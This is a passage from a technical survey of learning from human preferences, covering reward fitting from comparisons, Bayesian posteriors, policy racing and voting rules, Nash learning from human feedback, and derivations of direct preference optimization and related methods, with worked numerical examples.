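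This crude method nevertheless did well in their experiments. They compared it with a Bayesian method on three tasks: navigating a small grid, balancing a bicycle and swinging a pendulum upright. Neither was better on all three tasks, but the linear program fitted the weights in less than a tenth of a second, while the Bayesian method took between 80 and 150 seconds. On a fourth task, swinging up a two-jointed arm, the linear program's median score after 15 rounds was −211, against −385 for an earlier preference-based algorithm. However, the comparisons came from the true reward and contained no errors. Coping with errors is the main advantage of a Bayesian method, so this was not a demanding test of whether the extra computation is worthwhile.

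These two methods also cast doubt on part of the 2013 argument, in which Wirth and Fürnkranz listed preference-based inverse reinforcement learning as a problem that existing methods could not solve. It was more a new use of old methods than a new problem, since a ranking method from web search had already handled it in 2011, and their own 2016 solution was Ng and Russell's linear program with different inequalities.

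Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry penalty, a logistic loss that keeps falling as d grows but by less and less, so a very large d on one comparison cannot offset many errors on others. Their larger change was to replace the weighted sum of features chosen by hand in advance with a neural network, which takes what the program observes and does at one step and outputs a reward for that step.

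The steps of the Preference Problem Cycle run at the same time here. While a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy, people compare clips of its behaviour and the program refits the reward network to all the answers so far. Comparisons don't determine the zero point or scale of the rewards, so the program shifts and scales them to have an average of zero and a constant spread. It also penalizes large weights in the network, because without a limit, a network that fits every answer could always raise the probability of those answers by making all its rewards larger.

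With 700 comparisons from people, this method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robot tasks. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. Earlier methods asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons, but their clips were so short that this took less than ten times as much human time. According to *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), most later methods follow their approach closely and add only ways to use fewer comparisons or improve the policy learning.

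**Bayesian posteriors.** The methods above each return one utility function, whereas a Bayesian method keeps many and gives each a probability. To update, it multiplies each function's probability by the probability of the observed answer under that function. Suppose the robot with the cup initially considers the tolerant and the careful owner equally likely. The probability that the owner is careful is 57% after the demonstration of B and 36% after the owner prefers A to C.

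If route B closes, this robot should still take C, even though A is probably the better choice. Taking A if the owner is careful would be a worse mistake than taking C if the owner is not. The average penalty for a spill over the two possibilities is about 2.04, just above the value of 2 at which A and C are equally good. If the owner prefers A to C a second time, the average falls to about 1.8 and the robot should take A. When utility is linear in the weights, a program that maximizes expected utility needs only the average weights. The rest of the distribution is useful for deciding what to ask next or estimating how badly a policy might do, among other things.

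The Bayesian approach takes far less computation with comparisons than with demonstrations. Testing a candidate reward against a demonstration requires an estimate of how good the demonstrator's other options were, which usually means solving a whole reinforcement learning problem for every candidate. With a comparison, the program only adds up the rewards along two recorded trajectories. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, generated 100,000 candidate rewards for an Atari game in about five minutes on a laptop. They estimated that the standard method for demonstrations would take more than ten hours for a single candidate. Part of their speed came from varying only the last layer of a network they had already trained, but most of the difference is probably due to skipping the reinforcement learning.

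### Value, return or reward

The methods so far differ in how they fit a utility function. What the fitted number measures is a separate question, and it affects whether the function is still useful elsewhere. The 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues distinguishes three kinds of utility. The weights a = 2 and b = 3, which make A worth 3, B worth 4 and C worth 2, can illustrate all three.

A value-based utility measures how well things will go from a given state onwards. The junction where the three routes divide is worth 4, because the best route from there is B. A program that can predict where its actions lead can easily choose what to do by moving to the state with the highest value. But if someone closes route B, the junction is worth only 3, so the stored value is wrong even though the owner still wants the same things. Value-based utilities depend on a particular policy in a particular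 environment, and Wirth and colleagues conclude that they are hard to transfer.

A return-based utility scores a whole trajectory. The scores for A and C are still correct after the closure. Whether the function works in another building depends on its features. Speed and spills mean the same everywhere, but the clusters in Akrour and colleagues' method carry over only if similar sensor readings indicate similar situations. A return-based utility also doesn't show which steps produced the score, so the program has to search among complete policies, as Akrour and colleagues' program did.

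A reward-based utility gives a number to each step, in this case 2 for each unit of speed and −3 for a spill. A robot in a new building can run ordinary reinforcement learning on these numbers and find a route that no one has compared. Of the three utilities, this one is closest to what standard inverse reinforcement learning produces. Wirth and colleagues consider it easy to transfer because it doesn't depend on how the environment responds to actions.

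That is true of a correct stepwise reward, but less clearly so of one fitted to comparisons. Christiano and colleagues' robots did slightly better with a reward learned from 1,400 comparisons made by a program than with the true reward. They suggest that the network had learned to reward behaviour that usually comes before high rewards. Such a reward speeds up learning, but it is partly a prediction of what will happen next. To that extent, the network had learned a value-based utility, which could become wrong if the environment changed.

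Comparisons also constrain only a trajectory's total utility. If a three-step trajectory is worth 4, its steps could be worth 4, 0 and 0, or 1, 1 and 2, and the comparison would come out the same. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, argue that methods which fit utilities to whole segments but use them step by step give the policy an unreliable signal. Their method instead updates the policy according to how much better or worse than expected a whole segment was, and it outperformed existing methods on simulated robot tasks. This partly revives the return-based approach and suggests that stepwise utilities are often less trustworthy than totals.

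Stepwise rewards also assume that the person's judgement can be divided among the steps. If an owner forgives one spill but not two, no fixed penalty per spill is right unless the robot's description of the state includes whether it has already spilled. A return-based utility could handle this with a feature for "more than one spill".

### Where the analogy stops

All this concerns what a program can infer from data it already has. Comparisons and demonstrations differ more in where the data come from, because with comparisons the program usually supplies the trajectories itself.

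Akrour and colleagues described their 2011 method as a variant of inverse optimal control, another name for inverse reinforcement learning, in which the robot gives the demonstrations. One advantage is that the robot can perform every behaviour it demonstrates. Their next paper, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), gives swarm robotics as a case where an expert can hardly write a reward or demonstrate the behaviour. A person may know what a swarm should achieve without knowing what any one robot in it should do.

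The program's trajectories may also all be bad, so it is important not to treat the winner of a comparison as a demonstration. Suppose the robot has discovered only routes A and C, and the owner prefers A. This comparison implies that b ≤ 2a. A program that treated A as a demonstration would also conclude that A is at least as good as B, so that b ≤ a. This is false for an owner with a = 1 and b = 1.5, and the robot would keep spilling coffee on route A after discovering route B. A demonstration is so informative because the person chose it from a larger set of options, but assuming that larger set is harmful if the person never chose from it.

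Another difference is that the program can collect comparisons of new trajectories as its behaviour changes. Christiano and colleagues tested how much this matters by running a version that collected all its comparisons at the start of training, and it did poorly. In Pong, the network had learned only part of the true reward from the early clips, so the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. It then played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

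Finally, learning from comparisons needs no demonstrator, so a demonstrator's skill can't limit the result. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in under an hour of human time, and it is hard to see how anyone could have demonstrated this. But inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations can also surpass the demonstrator. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis assumed that the demonstrator makes mistakes, used a formula like that of Jeon and colleagues for each action, and found policies that did clearly better than the demonstrator, as measured by the demonstrator's own reward. This works if the mistakes are random enough that the preferences can still be inferred. Someone who consistently does the wrong thing, for lack of skill or because they don't know of a better way, will seem to prefer it.

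Learning from comparisons is limited instead by what the person can judge. In the Atari game Q\*bert, the program trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, possibly because the short clips people compared were confusing and hard to judge.

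## Why comparing policies without a utility function is apprenticeship learning

A program can also use a person's preferences between trajectories to compare its policies directly, without learning a utility function that explains those preferences. It keeps the better policy and looks for one that is better still. This counts as apprenticeship learning because the only result is a policy, just as Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covered the learned driving policy and not the reward weights behind it. Abbeel and Ng had a driver to match, but a method that learns from comparisons usually has no expert to set the standard, so it first has to define what makes one policy better than another.

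Comparing policies without a utility function is difficult because people compare trajectories, and one policy can produce many of them. A robot following the same policy for carrying a cup may succeed on one run and spill on the next because someone bumps into it. The program needs a utility function to average over such runs. Wirth and Fürnkranz call the step from trajectories to policies the key step of the learning problem, and in their conclusion they name it as the most prominent question for relation-based methods.

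### Three ways to rank policies

Their survey lists three rules for deciding that policy 1 is at least as good as policy 2:

| Rule | Condition | Can leave policies unranked? | Can go in a circle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | every trajectory of policy 1 is at least as good as every trajectory of policy 2 | yes, usually | no |
| Stochastic dominance | for every trajectory T, policy 1 is at least as likely as policy 2 to produce something as good as T | yes | no |
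| Probabilistic dominance | a random trajectory of policy 1 beats a random trajectory of policy 2 at least as often as it loses | no | yes |

Dominance works well when nothing is random, since each policy then produces a single trajectory from a given start. Otherwise it is far too strict. Suppose that in a cold room, one thermostat policy randomly turns the heater on 99% of the time and another does so 1% of the time. Each can produce any trajectory that the other can, so neither dominates, even though the first is clearly better.

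Stochastic dominance handles this case, because the first policy is more likely to reach any given level of warmth. Suppose a person can rank all the trajectories from worst to best. If one policy stochastically dominates another, its average utility is at least as high under every utility function that agrees with the ranking. If neither dominates, some of these functions favour one policy and some the other. Stochastic dominance therefore ranks two policies exactly when the order of the trajectories is enough to determine which policy is better.

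*Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning: A Formal Framework and a Policy Iteration Algorithm* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) extends the rule to trajectories that a person cannot compare. For example, four delivery runs might include a bad one, a good one, and two in between that the person cannot rank because one is faster and the other safer. One policy produces the bad, fast, safe and good runs with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 20% and 50%, and another with probabilities of 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%. The first policy dominates because, for each of the four runs, it is at least as likely to match or beat that run. It has a 70% chance of matching or beating the fast run, for instance, compared with 50% for the second policy. But many pairs of policies remain unranked, so there may be several optimal policies instead of one.

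Probabilistic dominance is the least demanding criterion. A program only has to estimate how often one policy's trajectories beat another's, and it can always compare two policies this way. But the comparisons may form a cycle, in which policy A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

### Three policies that beat each other in a circle

Take nine trajectories, ranked from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), and three policies that each produce three of them with equal chance:

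| Policy | Trajectories | Average rank | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2, 4, 9 | 5 | Y |
| Y | 1, 6, 8 | 5 | Z |
| Z | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | X |

There are nine equally likely pairings of a trajectory from X with one from Y. X's 9 beats all three of Y's trajectories, and its 4 and 2 each beat only the 1, so X wins 5 times in 9. Between Y and Z, the 8 wins three pairings and the 6 wins two, so Y also wins 5 times in 9. Between Z and X, the 7 and the 5 win two pairings each and the 3 wins one, so Z wins 5 times in 9.

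The person behind these comparisons would always choose the higher-ranked of two trajectories, so the circle comes entirely from chance. The average ranks don't help either, because all three are 5. Averaging ranks would also assume that every step from one rank to the next is equally important, and that assumption is itself a utility function.

Stochastic dominance does not rank any two of these policies, and it should not. If only the trajectory ranked 9 is good enough, X is the best policy, because only X ever produces it. If any trajectory ranked 6 or above is good enough, Y is best, because it succeeds two times in three. If the trajectories ranked 1 and 2 are accidents, Z is best, because it never has one. All three answers agree with the person's ranking of the trajectories. To choose among them, a program needs either information about how much better one trajectory is than another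 or a rule that does not require that information.

### Racing policies against each other

Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues, in *Preference-based Evolutionary Direct Policy Search* (2013), chose such a rule. They started from an evolutionary search, which generates a group of policies, keeps the best few, and uses them to generate the next group. Normally the search scores each policy by its average return, but it then uses the scores only to sort the policies. Busa-Fekete and colleagues therefore replaced the scores with a race based on comparisons:

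1. Every policy still in the race produces another trajectory.
2. For each pair of policies, the program updates the fraction of comparisons that the first one wins. Two incomparable trajectories count as half a win for each side.
3. It puts a margin of error around each fraction. If the whole range lies above one half, the first policy beats the second.
4. Once a policy has enough wins or losses to settle whether it belongs among the best few, the program stops testing it, except where another policy's place still depends on the result.

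Because wins can form a circle, the race ranks policies by how many rivals each one beats, a method known in voting theory as the Copeland rule. X, Y and Z would tie with one win each. One drawback is that the ranking depends on which other policies are in the race. Adding a fourth policy that lost to X but beat Y and Z would put X ahead of Y and Z, although nothing about those three had changed.

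In a longer version, *Evolutionary Direct Policy Search using a Preference-based Racing Algorithm*, Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2014) justify this rule with the Smith set, the smallest group of policies that each beat every policy outside the group. If a race contained X, Y, Z and a policy that always did worse than all three, the Smith set would be X, Y and Z. With enough trajectories, the race will with high probability keep the whole Smith set or, if there isn't room for all of it, keep only policies from it. This guarantee covers a single race, not the whole search.

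The race needs a lot of data when policies are close. With n trajectories from each of two policies, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about √(1.84/n). Detecting that one policy beats the other 5 times in 9 requires a margin below 5.6 percentage points, which takes about 600 trajectories from each policy. The race compares every trajectory of one policy with every trajectory of the other, making 360,000 comparisons. Using each trajectory only once would guarantee the same margin with 600 comparisons, but that is still a lot for a person to judge for just two policies. In their 2014 experiments, Busa-Fekete and colleagues allowed at most 100 trajectories per policy, too few to detect such a narrow advantage reliably.

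A bigger problem is that the method needs new comparisons for every new pair of policies, as Wirth and colleagues point out. When the owner of the cup robot prefers route A to route C, a method that learns a utility function can use that answer to estimate the penalty for a spill, and so judge routes the owner has never seen. In the race, the same answer only counts in favor of one policy over another, and it is no longer useful once the search has replaced both.

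### Ranking actions instead of policies

Preference-based policy iteration, the voting algorithm from the 2013 survey, compares only first actions and follows the current policy after each one. It tries each action several times from the same state, so it needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state, which a robot in a real building doesn't have.

The theory in Fürnkranz and colleagues' paper uses stochastic dominance, but when the algorithm has no numerical rewards, it counts which action wins more comparisons. This is in effect probabilistic dominance between two policies that differ only in their first step. It is one way that preferences among heating, cooling and doing nothing can form a cycle.

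Preference-based policy iteration improves on earlier policy iteration by learning from states where no single action is clearly best. The earlier method trained a classifier to predict the best action and discarded such states. If heating and doing nothing are about equally good in some state, and both are clearly better than cooling, the earlier method discards the state, while preference-based policy iteration learns from both comparisons with cooling.

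Fürnkranz and colleagues tested this on balancing a pole on a cart. With three available actions, the earlier method could use 59% of the sampled states and the preference-based method 74%. With nine actions, which are harder to tell apart, the earlier method could use 27% and the preference-based method 78%. As the number of actions increased to 17, the earlier method succeeded less often, while the preference-based method's success rate hardly changed. The comparisons came from average numerical returns rather than human judgement, so the test measured only how well each method uses its data.

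This algorithm also discards its comparisons after each round, because a comparison that was correct for one policy may be wrong for the next. If the current policy never turns the heater off, cooling may be the best first action at 69°F, because it delays the overheating. Under a better policy, doing nothing would be best.

In ordinary policy iteration with exact values, choosing a better action in each state cannot make the policy worse, because values are expected returns and a gain in one state carries over to the states that lead to it. Fürnkranz and colleagues had no equivalent guarantee for preferences, and they left open when preferences between single actions are enough to find the best policy.

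### A test on simulated cancer patients

Both groups of researchers tested their methods on a simulation of chemotherapy in which the program chooses a dose each month. A higher dose shrinks the tumour but increases toxicity, and both a large tumour and high toxicity raise the risk of death. Earlier work on this simulation had used a numerical reward in which a death counted as −60, a figure that Fürnkranz and colleagues considered rather arbitrary.

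The program used a rule for comparing two treatments instead of a reward. Survival is better than death, and two deaths are incomparable. If the patient survives both treatments, one is better only if it is at least as good on both the highest toxicity and the final tumour size. To decide between two doses, the program simulated ten pairs of treatments. Four doses make six pairs, so a single state could require 60 comparisons. The policy it learned had a lower death rate than any constant dose or random dosing.

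In 2013 Busa-Fekete and colleagues compared more methods on a slightly harder version, in which the program's measurements of the patient were noisy. Each method could simulate 5,000 treatments:

| Method | Learns from | Deaths in 6 months | Deaths in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy racing | comparisons | 20.9% | 71.1% |
| Preference-based policy iteration | comparisons | 25.9% | 69.5% |
| Evolutionary search with average returns | reward | 28.3% | 72.4% |
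| SARSA, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm | reward | 33.7% | 75.5% |
| Best constant dose | nothing | 31.8% | 76.6% |

The first and third rows are the fairest comparison, because the two methods use the same kind of search and differ mainly in how they rank policies. Racing did clearly better over six months and only slightly better over twelve.

However, the comparison rule puts survival before everything else, whereas the reward trades it off against toxicity and tumour size. The preference-based methods may have saved more patients because their instructions gave survival more weight. A later result supports this: when Busa-Fekete and colleagues changed the simulation in 2014 so that more patients survived, the preference-based methods earned no more reward than constant or random doses, yet had the highest survival rate. The researchers concluded that the reward did not express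 the real objective. This is a good argument for comparisons when nobody knows what number to put on a death, but it doesn't show that a program does better without a utility function. A larger penalty for death might have closed the gap. Also, no person made these comparisons, and few doctors would have time to make thousands of them.

### Recovering an expert's policy from comparisons

The third algorithm that avoids fitting a utility function uses the comparisons to infer a policy that an expert has in mind. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), assume that the expert prefers whichever of two short trajectories is closer to what this policy would have produced from the same starting state. The distance between two trajectories is the sum of their differences at each step.

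Suppose the expert's thermostat policy would take a room from 65°F to 67°F, then 69°F, then 70°F, and that the distance between two runs is the sum of only their temperature differences at each step. Attempt A gives 67, 68 and 69, so its distance from the expert's run is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. Attempt B gives 69, 70 and 70, so its distance is 2 + 1 + 0 = 3. The expert should therefore prefer A, although B reaches 70°F sooner. If the expert's policy involves chance, the program uses the average distance from the trajectories that policy might produce.

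The expert can also make mistakes, especially when the distances are similar:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((distance of B − distance of A) / σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the one in the Bradley–Terry model, and σ sets how often the expert errs. With σ = 1, the expert prefers A with probability 84%. The program starts with a probability for every candidate policy and uses this formula to update these probabilities after each answer. At the end, it picks the most probable policy it has found.

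This is literally apprenticeship learning, since the aim is to do what the expert would do. But it still implicitly uses a utility function. For any fixed expert policy, the utility U of a trajectory is minus its average distance from the expert's trajectories. The formula then becomes Φ((U(A) − U(B)) / σ), so the person's answers depend only on a difference in utility. Apart from random errors, the expert's preferences between trajectories from the same start therefore can't form a cycle.

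The hidden utility also lets this method reuse comparisons, which policy racing can't do. The distance function links each answer to every candidate policy, including policies that produced neither trajectory, so the program can keep all its old answers and calculate how probable they would be if a new candidate were the expert's policy.

The comparison then depends on the distance function, and Wirth and colleagues warn that a meaningful one is hard to define in many domains. Suppose an expert walks around a table on the left in half of all runs and on the right in the other half, and the program measures only sideways position. A run on the left is at distance 0 from half of the expert's runs and 2 from the rest, for an average of 1. A run straight into the table is at distance 1 from all of them. The model therefore predicts that the expert has no preference between walking around the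 table and walking into it.

Wilson and colleagues tested the method on four standard control tasks, and it learned the expert's policy in all of them. Swinging up a two-jointed arm took only 25 randomly chosen comparisons. For driving an underpowered car out of a valley, 50 carefully chosen comparisons worked as well as more than 500 random ones. Policy racing needs many more comparisons. However, the expert was a program that compared trajectories by exactly the distance the learning method assumed, and a person who judged them differently would have been a harder test.

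The algorithm fits poorly into the relation-based group where Wirth and Fürnkranz put it, since it also gives every candidate policy a probability. Busa-Fekete and colleagues remark that it can be viewed as inverse reinforcement learning. That label and apprenticeship learning are both defensible, since the algorithm infers the policy behind the expert's answers. Whether a method counts as apprenticeship learning depends on what it is meant to produce, and the absence of a utility function isn't a reliable sign.

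### A policy that no other policy beats

A program can avoid the cycle among X, Y and Z by choosing one of them at random, with equal chance, before each run. Against X, this mixture wins half the time when it draws X, 4 times in 9 when it draws Y, and 5 times in 9 when it draws Z. The average is one half, and the same holds against Y and Z.

In 2014 Busa-Fekete and colleagues proved that an unbeaten randomized policy exists under fairly mild conditions, mainly that small changes to a policy have small effects. Their proof treats the comparison as a game in which two players each pick a policy, and the one whose trajectory the person prefers wins. If both players use an unbeaten policy, neither can gain by switching, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. They did not build an algorithm to find such a policy, and their racing algorithm looks instead for the policies with the most wins. *A Survey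 of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits work from 2023 with first making an unbeaten policy the goal of learning, although that goal is already recognizable in the 2014 proof.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, brought the idea to language models. Their objective is

π\* = the policy π that maximizes the minimum, over all policies π′, of P(π beats π′)

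π's minimum win rate can be at most one half, because an opponent can always copy π. A preference model trained on people's comparisons estimates the win rates by predicting how likely a randomly chosen person is to prefer one answer to another. The same comparisons can be reused for new policies, because the model can predict preferences between answers from policies that didn't exist when people were asked.

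Unlike a reward model, a preference model can represent cyclic preferences, which may be common when a system pools the answers of people who disagree. Munos and colleagues give an example with three answers and three groups of people, each of which cares about only one pair of answers. The first group prefers answer 2 to answer 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, a reward model scores answer 1 slightly higher than the others, and a policy that maximizes the score always produces answer 1. The equilibrium uses answers 1, 2 and 3 in 35%, 35% and 30% of cases, respectively. If the first group grew to slightly more than a third of the population, the reward-maximizing policy would switch entirely to answer 2, while the equilibrium would hardly change.

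To find the equilibrium, the program trains its policy against an opponent and uses the preference model's output as the reward. Munos and colleagues used a blend of the current policy and the original language model as the opponent. They compared the method with ordinary RLHF on text summarization and considered the results promising, but they used another language model to choose the winners, so the results are only indirect evidence of what people would prefer.

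*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) showed that a separate opponent is unnecessary. The game is symmetric, so a policy can play against itself. The program samples several trajectories from its current policy, compares every pair, and rewards each trajectory with the fraction of comparisons it wins. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then updates the policy. Neither this method nor direct preference optimization trains a separate reward model, but only direct preference optimization assumes that a hidden reward explains the comparisons.

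The comparison gives each trajectory a number, but this isn't a fixed utility because it depends on the policy the trajectory is compared against. The trajectory ranked 6 beats two of X's three trajectories, so its reward against X is 2/3. If the policy improves until it produces only trajectories 7, 8 and 9, the same trajectory's reward is 0.

On simulated control tasks, Swamy and colleagues compared self-play with a method that repeatedly refits a reward model. When the comparisons followed a true reward, self-play learned from fewer samples. When the researchers flipped some of the answers at random, the two methods did about equally well. Self-play also handled a preference for a high return over the first three quarters of a trajectory without crossing a threshold in the last quarter, which no reward for single steps can express. When pooled preferences formed a cycle, self-play consistently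 found the unbeaten mixture, while the reward model always led to a deterministic policy.

Self-play can cycle. If a policy mostly plays X, training can move it towards Z, which beats X, then towards Y, and then back to X. Swamy and colleagues' guarantee therefore applies to the average of all the policies from training, and the last one may still be cycling. For a large language model, storing all the earlier versions is impractical. Munos and colleagues proved that in a simplified setting their last policy does converge, though to the equilibrium of a modified game that penalizes moving away from the original model. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that the last policy converges for a simple form of self-play, but its analysis also reveals a possible limit on stability. To address this, the paper proposes Nash Prox, which adds a proximal point method. Such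 methods generally solve a series of easier problems, each of which penalizes large moves away from the previous solution. The paper also reports tests on language models that support the method.

All these methods discard the strength of a preference. Swamy and colleagues point out that if a reward function explains the comparisons, the unbeaten policy is also the best policy for that reward. This is true if the program can choose its trajectory freely, as a language model can choose its answer, because the best answer then loses to no other, but it can fail when chance limits the choice. Suppose trajectory 9 is worth 100 and every other trajectory is worth its rank. X then has an average utility of about 35, compared with 5 for Y and Z. If these are the only policies available, the unbeaten mixture uses X only a third of the time. Munos and colleagues also warn that maximizing a reward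 and winning comparisons can lead to different policies, even when the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly.

Choosing the policy that wins the most comparisons can be dangerous, because counting wins ignores how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose one robot delivers coffee ten seconds faster than another in nine runs out of ten and scalds someone in the tenth, while the slower robot never hurts anyone. The faster robot wins 90% of the comparisons, so a method that counts wins will choose it. A utility function can represent that a burn matters far more than ten seconds, but how much more is hard to learn from comparisons. If everyone always prefers a slow delivery to a burn, we can infer that the difference in utility is large, but not an upper limit on it.

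## Training a policy directly while assuming a hidden reward

A method can assume that a utility function lies behind the comparisons, and so account for how strong a preference is, without training a separate model of that function. The best-known example is direct preference optimization, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived for language models in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Ordinary RLHF first fits a reward model that scores answers, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores. Rafailov and colleagues showed that adjusting the language model to fit the comparisons directly can replace both stages.

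### Deriving the loss

The second stage of RLHF does more than maximize reward. It also penalizes the policy for departing from a reference policy, π_ref, which is usually the language model as it was before this stage. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answer on which the reward model is accurate. For a prompt x, the policy π should maximize the average, over the answers y that it produces, of

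r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here r is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, which is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise.

**The best policy.** Both terms fit inside a single logarithm, because r − β log(π / π_ref) equals −β log(π / (π_ref · exp(r/β))). The quantity π_ref · exp(r/β) is almost a policy, except that its values do not add up to 1. Let Z(x) be their sum over all possible answers. Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper policy:

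π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective is then β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is smallest when π equals π\*, so π\* maximizes the objective.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers and β = 1:

| Answer | Reference policy | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Best policy | log(best / reference) |
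|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 18% | −1.03 |
| B | 30% | 1 | 0.82 | 29% | −0.03 |
| C | 20% | 2 | 1.48 | 53% | 0.97 |

Z is the sum of the fourth column, 2.79. The best policy favours C but still produces A fairly often, because the reference policy did. With β = 2 the penalty is heavier, so the best policy stays closer to the reference, with probabilities of 33%, 32% and 35%.

**The reward in terms of the policy.** Solving the same equation for the reward gives

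r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last column of the table equals the reward minus 1.03, the logarithm of Z. A program can easily calculate the first term for any answer, but not Z(x), because a real prompt has too many possible answers to sum over.

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels. The last column gives a difference of 2 between C and A, as the true rewards do, so both give an 88% probability that a person prefers C to A.

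**The loss.** The program now treats the policy as the unknown and looks for the one that makes the recorded choices most probable. For a chosen answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the penalty is

−log σ(β log(π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). This is the Bradley–Terry penalty from before, with log ratios in place of utilities.

Training starts at the reference policy, where both ratios are 1 and the penalty is 0.69. Each update makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The size of the update depends on the probability the current policy gives to the opposite choice, which is 50% at the start and 12% once the difference reaches 2. The language model could degenerate without this weighting. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, the weighted method matched or outperformed reinforcement learning at controlling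 sentiment, summarizing text and answering single prompts.

### One network for both problems

Direct preference optimization is a method for preference-based apprenticeship learning, because it takes comparisons and produces a policy. It also performs preference-based inverse reinforcement learning, because the log ratio β log(π / π_ref) is a reward function, usually called the implicit reward, and training fits it to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model. The trained network can therefore be sampled to produce behaviour, and any answer can be scored by comparing the network's probabilities with those of the reference policy. The 2012 method by Wilson and colleagues, which assumes a hidden utility, had a similar structure.

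The formula for the reward is also inverse reinforcement learning in the original sense, since it takes a policy assumed to be optimal and returns a reward that explains it. Ng and Russell's condition left many candidates, including a reward of zero everywhere. The penalty removes most of this ambiguity, because under a reward of zero the only optimal policy is the reference policy itself. The reward is then determined up to a constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards that differ only by such constants predict the same comparisons and have the same optimal policy, and that under mild assumptions one reward in every group of such rewards can be written as a log ratio. The implicit reward can therefore be used to rank answers to one prompt, but not to compare answers to different prompts.

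### Tasks with many steps

The derivation treats a whole answer as one action. A robot takes many actions, and the two clips a person compares may begin in different states, so the normalizing term no longer cancels. *Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) solves this with a learned value function.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms learn a Q-function. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, and V(s) is the value of state s under that policy. The two are related by

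Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · (the average of V over the next states)

A program that has Q and V can therefore calculate the reward by subtraction. Suppose a thermostat with γ = 0.9 receives a reward of 1 for every comfortable step, and that switching the heater on makes the room comfortable from the next step onwards. The value V of a room that stays comfortable is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If Q is 9 for switching the heater on, the reward for this step is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, which is correct because the room is still cold. For a fixed policy, each reward function has exactly one Q-function and vice versa, so there is no need to learn both.

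Inverse preference learning adds up these calculated rewards over each clip, puts the totals into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts Q to fit the comparisons. It alternates this with improving the policy, since a bad policy's Q-function could fit the comparisons equally well. It also penalizes large rewards, because Q could otherwise keep growing. Adding 1 to every reward does not affect comparisons between clips of equal length, but with γ = 0.9 it raises every Q-value by 10. When Hejna and Sadigh removed the penalty, the score on one simulated hopping task fell from 74 to 10.

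This qualifies the earlier point that value-based utilities are hard to transfer. If the program knew which states followed which actions in the old environment, the reward it calculates from a stored value may still be valid after the value itself goes out of date.

Hejna and Sadigh also compared inverse preference learning with a version that fitted a separate reward first, using eight datasets of comparisons from real people. Inverse preference learning came close to this version or beat it on six datasets and did clearly worse on two, scoring 75 against 103 on one. It used fewer parameters, and its results varied less between runs. Its main weakness is that the implicit reward and the policy both keep changing during training, which sometimes made learning unstable. In a single-step task there is no next state, so Q equals the reward. With a suitable penalty for departing from the reference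 policy, the method then becomes direct preference optimization.

Contrastive preference learning, by Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), also does without the value function. It assumes that people judge a clip by its regret rather than its total reward. Regret is how far the clip's actions fall short of the best available ones. If the objective also rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied, an action's shortfall is proportional to the logarithm of its probability under the best policy. The program can then predict a comparison from the policy alone. Without discounting or scaling, suppose the policy gives the two actions in one clip probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and those in another 0.2 and 0.5. The products are 0.4 and 0.1, so the person should prefer the first clip with probability 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80%. Training adjusts the policy until such predictions match the data.

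On six simulated robot-arm tasks, this method took about 60% as long as one that fitted a reward first, and it usually gave better policies when each clip appeared in many comparisons. But a program generated those comparisons using regret, the same quantity that the method assumes preferences depend on. In Hejna and colleagues' test with a few hundred or fewer comparisons from real people, the method beat the same reward-first method on three of four datasets and did much worse on the fourth. For that test, they first trained a model to predict people's preferences between clips and used it to label more pairs, so the method was no longer entirely direct. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on a version that includes a reference policy, as direct preference optimization does.

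### When the two routes should agree

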